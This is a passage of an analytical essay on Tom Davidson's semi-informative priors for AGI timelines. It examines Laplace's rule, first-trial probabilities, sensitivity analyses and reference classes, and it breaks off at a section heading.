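Davidson accepts that a constant chance is the wrong model for anyone who is confident of an end-point, like the forecaster who was 90% sure that AGI takes between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOP. If the constant-chance model starts with one virtual success and V virtual failures, the chance of success within those 20 tenfold steps is 20/(V + 20), so 90% requires V to be about 2.2. The chance of success within the first three steps, by 10²³ FLOP, is then 3/(V + 3), or 57%, whereas a log-uniform distribution with the same 90% gives 13.5%.

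A little more confidence makes things worse. At 95%, V drops to 1.05, and the formula gives 49% after a single step and 74% after three. (Davidson's own figures are slightly higher, over 50% and over 75%.)

The log-uniform distribution has a corresponding weakness, because the end-point determines the probability of every step. If the 80% covered the range up to 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹, the conservative forecast would rise from 15% to 22%, and if it covered the range up to 10⁵¹, the forecast would fall to 9.5%. Davidson therefore recommends the distribution only to people who have a real reason for their end-point. The amount of computation in evolution may be such a reason, but it is evidence about brains, which the hermit doesn't have. Davidson includes it but admits that it departs from the spirit of the exercise.

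He suggests a log-normal distribution over compute as another option for someone with an end-point. When each trial is a 1% increase in compute, this is a bell curve over the number of trials, so the chance that the next trial succeeds keeps rising as earlier ones fail. If the log-normal is over calendar years instead, the chance of success in the next year, given none so far, eventually falls. A forecaster who chooses a log-normal therefore has to specify whether it is over compute or years before she can know whether a long run of failure should lower the chance of success she expects.

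### Keeping several distributions

The academic reviewer who asked about adequacy thought a forecaster should keep a set of weighted distributions rather than choose one, and should not average them into a single probability, because that would hide her uncertainty. The reviewer was also more worried than Davidson about research that proceeds in sequence, where each breakthrough changes the odds of the next.

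Davidson replied with an example of when the average matters. Suppose investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted models, one implies that AGI is near and four that it is far off. Investing is worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so a forecaster who maximizes the average doesn't invest. A more cautious rule is to minimize the largest regret under any of the models, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the alternative. The largest regret is 2 for not investing and 1 for investing, so under that rule she invests.

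## The first-trial probability and the sensitivity analysis

Changing the shape of the distribution usually moves Davidson's forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, but lowering the first-trial probability from Laplace's 1/2 to 1/300 cuts the forecast from 20% to 4.2%. Davidson considers the first-trial probability the most important input and the hardest to estimate.

### Even odds for the first year

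With a uniform prior on p, the first-trial probability is 1/2, which implies that people in 1956 should have been 91% sure of seeing AGI within ten years. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance about p, is not much better. It starts with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so it also gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year, and an 82% chance within ten years.

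Davidson rejects the 50% first-trial probability given by Laplace's rule because the hermit already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Under the rule, only the failures so far lower the probability of AGI arriving next year, so the estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

In the online discussion of the report, a reader who was still tempted by Laplace's rule pointed to the optimism of the field's founders. Davidson replied that he didn't know whether they would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year, but that 50% would have been too high anyway. Even the unusually quick and dramatic advances on his list took more than 50 years on average, and the list left out the many projects that failed. He accepted the founders' optimism as a reason for a fairly high first-trial probability, but not for one as high as 50%. He also admitted that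 knowing AGI hadn't arrived might have influenced his own, much lower range. If so, he counted the failures twice, once in the starting estimate and again in the update, and his forecast is too low.

Laplace's rule has the same problem with other unprecedented events. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, Davidson points out that it would have given nuclear war a 50% chance in 1950, just after a second country acquired nuclear weapons. He still accepts the rule when a long record outweighs anything a forecaster could have known at the start. His example is Christianity, which he expects to last a long time mainly because it already has.

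Issawiki's short entry *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* disputes another of Davidson's examples. Davidson imagines someone who sees that a new building has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for one more. He calls this a mistake because most buildings last far longer. The entry agrees that a forecaster should use what she knows about other buildings, but argues that if she had never seen one, the guess would be reasonable, though wrong. This is a fair defence of the rule for someone with nothing to compare. The hermit isn't in that position, because he knows how other research fields have fared, even if none of them closely resembles AI.

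### Removing the dependence on trial length

The 91% also depends on counting in years. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones, because Laplace's single virtual failure lasts only as long as one trial. Davidson's remedy is to fix the probability q of success over a stated period of Y years. With one virtual success, the virtual failures must then last a total of

V = Y(1 − q)/q

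years. A 25% chance in the first century, for example, makes V 300 years, whether the forecaster counts them as 300 yearly failures or 3,600 monthly ones.

The reader who was tempted by Laplace's rule also argued that trial length no longer matters, and Davidson agreed that it matters little once the rule implies that AGI should already have happened. For 2036, Laplace's rule gives 19.5% with two-year trials and 20.0% with monthly ones. The 20% is therefore wrong for some reason other than its dependence on trial length, but that dependence shows that the rule's starting point doesn't represent anyone's opinion about AGI.

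Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, try to fix the problem without adding any information about the subject. They imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Ada treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of having no earthquakes. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade into ever shorter trials moves the answer towards 1/2. Ada and Byron disagree because, before seeing any data, Ada gave a decade without earthquakes a chance of 1/2 and Byron gave it 1/11.

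To avoid this, Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a continuous rate of events, λ, and require that the forecaster's weights on λ stay the same when she changes her unit of time. Only weights proportional to 1/λ satisfy this condition. After S events in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is then

(1 + t/T)^(−S).

With no events so far, S is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance that none will ever happen. For unprecedented events, the paper therefore lets the trials in Laplace's rule become infinitely short. The chance of no event is then 1/(1 + t/T), as if one event had already happened. A simple form of Solomonoff induction, a theory that gives more weight to simpler explanations, leads to the same result.

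This is the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen derived, so it gives AGI the same 20% chance by 2036. It doesn't depend on units, but its forecast is still optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their rule is a poor guide when success is expected to take a long time and the record is short. In such cases, they think it is better to include prior knowledge in the starting estimate, as Davidson does.

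### Testing the inputs around Laplace's value

Davidson's first sensitivity analysis begins with Laplace's rule, a 1956 start and calendar-year trials, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tested | Forecast for 2036 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-time | 1800 to 2000 | 7% to 43% | 6 |
| Trial definition | Several, including one researcher-year | 14% to 71% | 5 |
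| Virtual successes | 0.5 and 1 | 11% to 20% | 2 |
| First-trial probability | 1/10,000 to 1/2 | 0.1% to 20% | about 125 |

(For 1/10,000 the formula gives 0.16%, which the last ratio uses.)

The first-trial probability has by far the largest effect on the forecast when effects are measured as ratios, though it ranks third in percentage points, behind the trial definition and the start-time. The ratio is more useful here because the forecasts range from a fraction of 1% to well over half, and the difference between 0.2% and 4% matters even though it is only a few percentage points.

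Davidson warns against trusting the values in this table, because a first-trial probability of 1/2 is much too high. With only one virtual failure, the forecast is close to k/(n + k), the share of all trials up to 2036 that come after 2020. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises that share from 16/80 to 16/36. Counting each researcher-year as a trial raises it even more, because a growing field does most of its work in its latest years. The analysis therefore overstates the importance of every input that affects how much the failures count.

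It also hides how little the first-trial probability affects the forecast over much of its range. Lowering this probability from 1/2 to 1/10 reduces the forecast only from 20% to 18%. Davidson uses the analysis only to show that this input is uncertain by several orders of magnitude and could bring the forecast close to zero.

### Realistic first-trial probabilities

His second analysis varies the first-trial probability around values he finds plausible. He prefers the range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which he takes from the records of comparable projects, and thinks values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify.

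How strongly the forecast responds can be worked out from the formula k/(N − 1 + n + k), where the first-trial probability is 1/N. Raising that probability by 1% lowers N by about 1%. The denominator then shrinks by N/(N − 1 + n + k) percent, while the numerator stays the same, so the forecast rises by

N/(N − 1 + n + k)

percent. Economists call such a ratio an elasticity. If it is 1, a percentage change in the input produces the same percentage change in the forecast, and if it is 0, the input has no effect. For 2036, n is 64 and k is 16, so the elasticity is N/(N + 79).

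| First-trial probability | 1/2 | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 | 1/3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.52% |
| Elasticity | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Share of the starting estimate left after 64 failures | 3% | 44% | 61% | 82% | 94% | 98% |

Doubling the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/500 nearly doubles the forecast, from 1.5% to 2.8%. Doubling it from 1/100 to 1/50 raises the forecast by about 40%, and doubling it from 1/4 to 1/2 raises the forecast by only 2%.

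The last row explains the difference. Someone who thought AGI had a 1/1000 chance each year isn't surprised by 64 years of failure, so she has little reason to change her estimate. Likewise, if the traveller wondering about rain had started at 1/50, ten dry days would have lowered her estimate only to 1/60. A low first-trial probability therefore carries over almost unchanged into the forecast, along with any error in it.

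The failures limit how much a forecaster can overestimate by setting the first-trial probability too high, but not how much they can underestimate by setting it too low. With calendar-year trials from 1956, the forecast can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however high the first-trial probability. The forecast varies by a factor of 24 between the outer limits for the first-trial probability, 1/3000 and 1/50. Davidson says that people could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more from the numbers he draws from comparable projects. Dividing a first-trial probability of 1/300 by three gives a forecast of 1.6%, and multiplying it by three gives 8.9%.

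Epoch AI's guide also notes that the framework depends heavily on the first-trial probability, but it gives Davidson's best guess as 4%. That is his calendar-year forecast for 2036. His best guess for the first-trial probability is 1/300, or 0.33%. A first-trial probability of 4% would give a forecast of 15%.

### Virtual successes and the start-time

Low first-trial probabilities also reduce the influence of the other inputs. With v virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(N + n/v), so half a virtual success makes 64 failures count as 128. If N is 100, this raises the denominator from 164 to 228 and lowers the estimate by 28%. If N is 1000, the denominator rises from 1,064 to 1,128, and the estimate falls by only 6%. Davidson's forecasts for 2036 show the same pattern:

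| Virtual successes | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability 1/100 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| First-trial probability 1/1000 | 0.93% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Increasing the number of virtual successes, v, soon stops changing the forecast, because the most it can do is cancel the effect of the failures. Lowering v can multiply that effect without limit. At v = 0.1, the 64 failures count as 640, and the three forecasts are within about a factor of two of each other because the first-trial probability now has little influence. Within Davidson's preferred range for v, 0.5 to 1, the forecast changes by less than one percentage point when the first-trial probability is 1/300.

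Even the drop from 8.9% to 6.4% at 1/100 overstates the effect of halving the virtual successes for a forecaster who starts from a judgement about a longer period. Halving them also lowers the chance of AGI in the first century from 50% to 43%, so a forecaster who meant to say 50% has to raise her first-trial probability. Davidson suggests about 1/50, which gives 8.0% for 2036. That is slightly too high, since it implies a 56% chance for the century. Matching the 50% requires about 1/68, which gives a forecast of 7.3%.

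The number of virtual successes matters more for distant dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the forecast for 2100 from 33% to 23%. The number also matters more when trials are defined by research or compute, because those versions include more failures. The same change lowers the central forecast for research trials from 7.9% to 5.8%.

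The start-time also matters less when the first-trial probability is low, since it too only changes how much failure there is to count.

### Ranking the inputs

The table below changes one input at a time. The first-trial probability for a calendar year is 1/300 in every row except the first. Unless otherwise noted, trials are calendar years, counting starts in 1956, and there is one virtual success.

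| Input | Values compared | Forecast for 2036 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 to 1/100 | 1.5% to 8.9% | 6.0 |
| Compute doublings worth one doubling of research (compute trials, $100 million) | 10 to 1 | 4.4% to 13% | 2.9 |
| Trial definition | Calendar year to compute | 4.2% to 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Start-time | 5000 BC, with less weight on early years, to 2000 | 2.7% to 4.8% | 1.8 |
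| Spending on the largest training run (compute trials) | $100 million to $100 billion | 6.9% to 12% | 1.8 |
| Achievements needed, with the first century's chance fixed | 1 to 100 | 4.2% to 6.9% | 1.6 |
| Yearly growth of research (research trials) | 7% to 16% | 6.0% to 9.7% | 1.6 |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% to 0% | 3.2% to 4.2% | 1.3 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 3.6% to 4.2% | 1.2 |

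The 9.5% for compute is the average of Davidson's results for low and high spending. His published central forecast for compute trials is 15%, but it also uses a different start-time and first-trial probability, so it doesn't belong in a comparison that changes one input at a time.

An input's rank depends on its elasticity and the width of its range. The first-trial probability ranks first because a forecaster has to choose it from a range that spans a factor of ten. The number of future trials, k, has a higher elasticity in the calendar-year version (0.96, compared with 0.79), because a 1% increase in k raises the numerator by 1% and the denominator by only 0.04%. But its range is narrower. The number of years between 2020 and 2036 is not in dispute, and Davidson's two spending levels for compute give numbers of future trials that differ by less than a factor of two.

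Some rows overlap in what they test. Counting trials by research instead of calendar years, with research growing 11% a year, puts about two and a half times as many trials into every past and future year. This has the same effect on the forecast as keeping calendar years and raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to about 1/122. Someone who thinks the 8% for research trials is too high could therefore express that by choosing a lower first-trial probability.

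The order also depends on the baseline used for the comparison. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, the same range of start-times gives forecasts from 4.0% to 12%, which differ by a factor of 3 instead of 1.8. If it is 1/1000, the factor is only 1.3.

### How the totals are put together

Davidson's headline forecasts of 1%, 8% and 18% are each an average over several versions of the model. He gives each version a starting weight, multiplies it by the probability of no AGI by the end of 2020 under that version, and then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. This shifts weight away from versions in which AGI was more likely to have arrived by then.

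| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Starting weight on calendar-year trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on research trials | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on compute trials | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth of research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
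| Spending on the largest run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5.3% | 20% | 35% |

The low and central cases start counting in 1956, except for one compute version in the central case. The high case starts its calendar-year and research trials in 2000. (Davidson's appendix lists 11% growth for the high case, but the 16% in his main table is the figure that reproduces the total of 18%.)

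In the low case, calendar-year trials give 1.4% and research trials give about 2.1%. Averaging these with the weight on impossibility gives 1.3%. The reweighting has almost no effect, since each version gave at least a 90% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2020.

The central case has more parts. The formulas from earlier sections reproduce it closely, at 7.4%, and show how much each part contributes:

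| Version | Starting weight | Weight after 2020 | Forecast for 2036 | Percentage points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 30% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Research | 30% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, converted from 1/300 | 5% | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
| Compute, even odds at a human lifetime's computation | 10% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute, even odds at evolution's computation | 15% | 18% | 16% | 2.8 |
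| AGI impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The evolution version contributes the most to the total, although it began with half the weight of the calendar-year version. Its forecast is high, and it gained weight in the update because it starts counting at 10²¹ FLOP and so had few failures by 2020. Moving its 15% weight to the compute version converted from 1/300 would lower the total from 7.4% to 5.9%.

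Nearly half of the central forecast comes from the two biological versions, which take their first-trial probabilities from estimates of computation in brains and evolution, so the choice of 1/300 does not affect them. Replacing 1/300 with 1/1000 in the other versions lowers the total from 7.3% to 4.8%, and replacing it with 1/100 raises the total to 10%. The first-trial probability for a calendar year therefore changes the total by a factor of about two over Davidson's preferred range, compared with six in the calendar-year version alone. It still matters more than the number of virtual successes or the start-time. By Davidson's own figures, the total is 6.6% with half a virtual success and 7.4% if the calendar-year and research trials start in 2000.

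In the high case, research trials contribute almost half of the 18%. They have a starting weight of 40% and a forecast of 25%. That forecast requires a first-trial probability of 1/100, 16% growth and a start in 2000.

### Changing inputs together

Testing one input at a time would not have predicted that 25%. In the calendar-year version, raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100 adds 4.7 percentage points to the forecast of 4.2%, and moving the start from 1956 to 2000 adds 0.6. If these effects added up, making both changes would give 9.5%, but the formula gives 12%. The failures between 1956 and 2000 lower a forecaster's estimate more if she starts at 1/100 than if she starts at 1/300, so leaving them out raises it more.

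The same interaction makes the start time look unimportant in the central case, where moving the start of the calendar-year and research trials from 1956 to 2000 adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the total. In the high case, the move adds nearly four points to a total of about 14%.

Reducing the number of virtual successes and starting the count later have effects that partly cancel. With calendar-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/100, going from one virtual success to half of one lowers the forecast from 8.9% to 6.4%, but if counting also starts in 2000, the forecast is 9.9%. Halving the virtual successes doubles the weight of each failure, but the later start leaves only 20 failures. Davidson found that making both changes also raises the forecast under his other trial definitions.

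Because the inputs interact, we also can't say exactly how much of the gap between 8% and 1% comes from the first-trial probability. Lowering only that input in the central case reduces the total from 7.4% to 4.8%. If the forecaster makes all the other changes first, the total is 3.0%, and lowering the first-trial probability then reduces it to 1.3%. This last step more than halves the forecast because the low case has no biological versions to keep the total higher.

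Davidson calls the low and high totals quite extreme because each combines several cautious or several aggressive choices. He also notes that someone with a low first-trial probability has no particular reason to expect slow growth in research or compute. If the choices are independent, all the low inputs together are much less plausible than any one of them. The totals of 1% and 18% are therefore reasonable outer limits for these inputs, but the probability that the right answer lies between them is unknown.

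## Choosing the reference classes

Davidson gets his first-trial probability of 1/300 from four reference classes: ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, transformative technologies under development in 2020, technologies that have already transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures. He chose these classes because he could get a usable number out of each, not because they resemble AGI most closely. He considers all four arguments fairly weak.

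### From a record to a probability

Hardly any ambitious projects succeed in their first year, so there is too little data to measure a first-trial probability directly, as Epoch AI notes. A forecaster can instead estimate the chance of success within a longer period and calculate the first-trial probability from that. With one virtual success, a 25% chance within 100 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/300. In Davidson's hypothetical example, researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years, which corresponds to 1/61.

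Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of Davidson's work, explains that this stage assumes the AI research effort is typical in size for a scientific field. Davidson allows for AI's faster growth later, when he counts trials in units of research or compute.

The table shows the forecast for 2036 based on each of his figures alone, assuming calendar-year trials, a 1956 start and one virtual success. For a first-trial probability of 1/N, the forecast is 16/(N + 79).

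| Reference class | First-trial probability | Type of figure | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology a field is trying to build | 1/3000 | Lower bound | Above 0.52% |
| Technology a field is trying to build | 1/300 | Conservative estimate | 4.2% |
| Technology a field is trying to build | 1/50 | Optimistic estimate | 12% |
| Transformative technologies attempted in 2020 | 1/100 | Conservative upper bound | Below 8.9% |
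| Transformative technologies attempted in 2020 | 1/300 | Aggressive upper bound | Below 4.2% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | 1/130 | Upper bound | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | Estimate | 6.4% |

The highest forecast is 24 times the lowest, even though every row uses the same constant-chance model. However, the highest is an optimistic estimate and the lowest is a floor. The three estimates alone differ by a factor of three.

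Some of the figures also contradict each other if taken literally. The optimistic 1/50 exceeds all three upper bounds, and the 1/170 from mathematics exceeds the aggressive one. Davidson treats every figure as suggestive, so he doesn't regard these conflicts as errors.

### Technologies a field is trying to build

Davidson considers this class the most relevant. AI researchers have aimed at AGI since the field began, and a reasonable proportion of experts think it may be possible within decades. His supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* gives examples of what science and engineering have achieved over similar periods:

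| Advance | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1930, strong nuclear force unknown | 1945, atom bomb | 15 |
| Molecular genetics | 1927, role of DNA unknown | 1957, link between DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
| Antibiotics | 1900, mostly folk remedies | 1962, most of today's classes on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900, no controlled powered flight | 1969, Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
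| Computing | 1945, first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, three billion internet users | 70 |
| Particle physics | 1895, electron unknown | 1970, standard model | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Chemical elements | 1789, Lavoisier's treatise | 1871, Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| Genetic engineering | 1927, role of DNA unknown | 2020, DNA editing in living cells | 93 |
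| Solar power | 1881, first panel | 2017, 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| Steam power | 1712, first commercial engine | 1860, 80% of US power | 148 |

The eleven advances took a mean of 78 years and a median of 75. Davidson says a naive reading would put the first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50, and he uses 1/50 as an optimistic estimate for someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker examples. The 1/50 estimate is very optimistic, since it gives even odds of success within about 50 years, and only two of the advances were that quick.

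Davidson acknowledges that he picked these examples because they succeeded, and he divides the first-trial probability by three to correct for this selection bias, which gives 1/300. He is also cautious because AGI may be harder than anything on the list and may require thousands of specialized systems.

The size of the correction is a guess, but we can calculate how many failures it implies. Nine of the eleven advances took less than 100 years. A probability of 1/300 implies a 25% success rate within a century, so the full list would need 36 projects. The 25 missing projects would all have been unfinished after a century, which is a little more than two failures for each success. The lower bound of 1/3000 would need nearly 270 failures. Davidson bases that bound on his view that it would be overconfident to give a serious research field less than a 3% chance of achieving a central aim in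 a hundred years, rather than on a count of projects.

He offers two reasons why the selection bias may be smaller than it looks. Most experts think AGI is feasible, which makes it more like the successes. And a year counts as a trial only if a serious field keeps working on AGI, which researchers would be unlikely to do for long if the project were hopeless. The second reason fits awkwardly with the model, in which every failed year lowers the estimated chance of success. If the field's survival is evidence that AGI is feasible, it should offset some of that decline.

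Better data would track attempts from the start, including those that fail. Such records exist for drugs, but they are of little use here because a company starting human trials already has a specific drug to test, and nobody in 1956 had a candidate AGI. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials gain approval, over roughly eight to ten years. Taking this as a 10% chance in nine years gives a first-trial probability of 1/82 and a 9.9% forecast for 2036.

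Davidson's start and end dates are also debatable. The flight entry spans 69 years because it ends with the Moon landing and the jumbo jet. If it ended with the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, it would span three. Solar power and steam power begin with a working device and end with widespread use, so their durations measure adoption more than invention. The difference matters because, according to AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical value but improves quickly. Davidson's definition requires AGI to match people at no greater cost. That standard is well beyond a first version, but AGI could meet it without anyone adopting it.

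Several of the examples don't fit the class. The standard model of particle physics, for example, is a theory, and no one in 1895 had set out to complete it. Davidson notes that pursuing an explicit goal may be less likely to succeed than exploring a new area flexibly, which is another reason to prefer a lower figure than the list suggests.

A single first-trial probability also discards the list's information about timing. Eight of the advances took more than 64 years, and four of those eight were complete by year 80. If AGI were certain to belong on the list, it would have a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. Adding the 25 failures lowers the chance to 4 in 33, or 12%. Davidson's model gives the same 25% for the century but only 4.2% for 2036, because it puts more of the successes in the early decades. Eleven durations with debatable dates can support neither a 12% forecast nor a constant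 chance.

### Transformative technologies under development

Davidson sets an upper bound on the first-trial probability by considering other fields that also have ambitious goals. A forecaster who gave every such project a high first-trial probability would have to expect many transformative technologies in the next decade. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. He expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive within ten years, which he converts into a first-trial probability below 1/100. If he expects fewer than 0.25, the bound drops to 1/300.

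These bounds depend on how long the fields have already been trying. Suppose each has n failed years behind it. With one virtual success, the expected number of technologies in the next ten years is

10 × 10/(N + n + 9).

A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 0.5 if n is about 90, and 1/300 gives 0.25 for the same n. The bounds would be 1/127 and 1/327 if all ten fields were as old as AI was in 2020, with 64 failed years, and 1/191 and 1/391 if they were all new. Older fields can have a higher first-trial probability because their failures have since reduced the estimate.

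The number of technologies matters just as much. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum version of Davidson's summary, suggested that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, reliable forecasts more than ten years ahead, and medicine that extends lives faster than people age. If the list grew from ten technologies to twenty and the expected number of successes stayed at 0.5, the bound would fall from 1/100 to 1/300.

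This argument also limits only the average chance across the ten technologies. If AGI had a 20% chance of arriving in the decade and the other nine had a little over 3% each, the expected number of arrivals would still be 0.5. The hermit in Davidson's thought experiment might reasonably treat AGI as typical because he has no evidence that it is easier than the others, but a forecaster who follows AI research might not.

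Davidson considers the class highly relevant in principle, because a method that gives absurd predictions for other technologies shouldn't be trusted for AGI. But he has very little confidence in the precise bounds.

### Technologies that transformed work and society

AGI would have very large effects, and developments on that scale are rare, so many people doubt that it will arrive soon. Davidson uses this reasoning to set another upper bound on the chance of AGI in a given year. That chance can't exceed the chance that some transformative development happens that year, which we can roughly estimate from how often such developments have happened in the past.

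He assumes that there have been two such developments (the usual candidates are the agricultural and industrial revolutions) and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to the amount of technological progress that year. This gives him a ceiling of 1/130.

The second assumption has a very large effect. Two events between 5000 BC and 2020 would be one per 3,510 calendar years. But Davidson weights ancient years by technological progress, so the years up to 1956 count as only 139 modern years and the whole period counts as 203. Two events in 203 years is about 1/100 per year, close to his bound. Starting early enough to include the whole agricultural revolution would lower this rate somewhat.

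Two events are also very little data. If the bound is proportional to the number of events, counting only one would lower it to 1/260, and the highest forecast for 2036 would fall from 7.7% to 4.7%. With three events, the bound would be 1/87 and the highest forecast 9.6%. Davidson admits there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's. The historical frequency would then be zero, and the forecaster would again face the problem that Laplace's rule addresses.

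A ceiling of 1/130 for AGI may be too low or too high. The historical average includes long periods when no one was trying to build anything transformative, so the fact that a whole field is now trying is some reason to go higher. But 1/130 covers all transformative technologies, and AGI is only one of them. If there are ten equally likely candidates, the probability for each is 1/1300, and the AGI forecast for 2036 is 1.2%.

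That calculation also conflicts with the previous class. A chance of 1/130 a year amounts to 0.08 transformative developments per decade, whereas Davidson's conservative bound for the ten technologies allows up to 0.5. The two could be reconciled by using "transformative" less strictly for the ten technologies, which Davidson elsewhere calls "high impact". But then they provide a looser limit on AGI.

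### Mathematical conjectures

The best data comes from mathematics. AI Impacts, a research group, studied how long notable conjectures take to solve and did not deliberately select hard ones. An unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. At that rate, mathematicians would solve half of a set of open conjectures in about 118 years.

Unlike Davidson's list of advances, these records can include unsolved problems, so the estimate doesn't depend on a guess about how many failures are missing. There may still be some selection bias, because a conjecture proved within a year has little time to become famous, while one that stays unproved for a century attracts attention for that reason. This bias would make 1/170 too low for conjectures in general.

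Davidson uses AI Impacts' figure of 1/170 as the chance of success in a project's first year. But that figure is the chance that an unsolved conjecture, whatever its age, is solved in its next year of research. One could equally apply the figure to AI in 2021, when the project was 64 years old. The first-trial probability would then be 1/106, and the forecast for 2036 would rise from 6.4% to 8.6%.

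He considers mathematics the least informative of his classes, because proving a conjecture is probably not much like developing AGI. One of the report's academic reviewers found the data more informative, arguing that AGI may depend on breakthroughs and that solved conjectures are evidence about how often breakthroughs occur. The reviewer added that the estimated frequency depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough.

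### The reference class problem

The disagreement over mathematics is an example of an old problem in philosophy. In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so one statistic suggests that living there would harm him and the other that it would help him.

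To estimate the prognosis of an English tuberculosis patient in Madeira, it would help to have data on other such patients. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who defined probability as a frequency, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, so their statistics are less reliable. The narrowest class for AGI contains only the project of building AGI, which is unfinished, so it provides no statistics on success.

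Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, as Davidson does. Philosophers often see it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, nobody has to choose a reference class, but then the theory gives no guidance on what to believe. If beliefs should follow the record of similar cases, someone has to decide which cases are similar.

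Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if all probabilities are conditional. The same thing can have a yearly chance of 1/170 considered as a notable conjecture and 1/300 considered as an ambitious technology, without contradiction. The forecaster still has to decide which to rely on, and Hájek doesn't claim to have solved that.

Hájek and Jeremy Strasser were among the academics who reviewed Davidson's report. A commenter in an online discussion quoted criticisms from their review and another one. Davidson replied that these criticisms were about overly precise numbers and the use of a single probability measure, not about whether the forecast was too high or too low. Davidson writes in the report that nothing beyond one significant figure is meaningful.

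Davidson also credits Hájek and Strasser with linking reference classes to virtual successes, which set how firmly a forecaster holds her first estimate. She should use many virtual successes if AGI clearly belongs to one class, whose members are all about equally hard, because she can then be confident of the estimate, and few if it might belong to several classes that differ in difficulty.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, there is a 90% chance that p lies between about 1/5800 and 1/100. With ten virtual successes, the range narrows to between about 1/550 and 1/190. The figures from Davidson's four classes run from 1/3000 to 1/50, so using ten virtual successes would greatly overstate their agreement. One virtual success fits this spread better, though it makes the optimistic 1/50 very unlikely.

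### Classes the reviewers proposed

Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, which he lists in a footnote to the original Open Philanthropy edition. He isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these classes would imply, but rough calculations show that they could widen the range considerably.

One class consists of six extremely hard ancient ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, predicting the future, making gold cheaply from lead, and flying to the Moon. People have achieved one of them. If each ambition is 2,000 years old, that is one success in about 12,000 years of trying. A first-trial probability of 1/12,000 would give a 0.13% chance of AGI by 2036, well below Davidson's floor. But for most of those 2,000 years, no scientific field was working on any of these ambitions, so this class has the same weakness as counting AI's failures from 5000 BC.

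Another possible reference class is the time between the first idea of a technology and its realization. The reviewers' examples are computers, which took about a century from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and flight, which took more than two thousand years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson's own list starts flight in 1900 and computing in 1945, after the first computer existed. A forecaster who agrees with him about which technologies resemble AGI could still get a very different figure by counting from the first idea.

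The reviewers also proposed hard business problems, and two classes based on gradual change rather than invention. For the latter two, a forecaster would treat AGI as equivalent to the automation of 90% of today's jobs, or to the world economy reaching some size. She could then extrapolate a trend without a first-trial probability. But automation and economic growth can happen without AGI, so she would also have to decide how closely the milestone matches AGI.

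### Do four weak arguments make a strong one?

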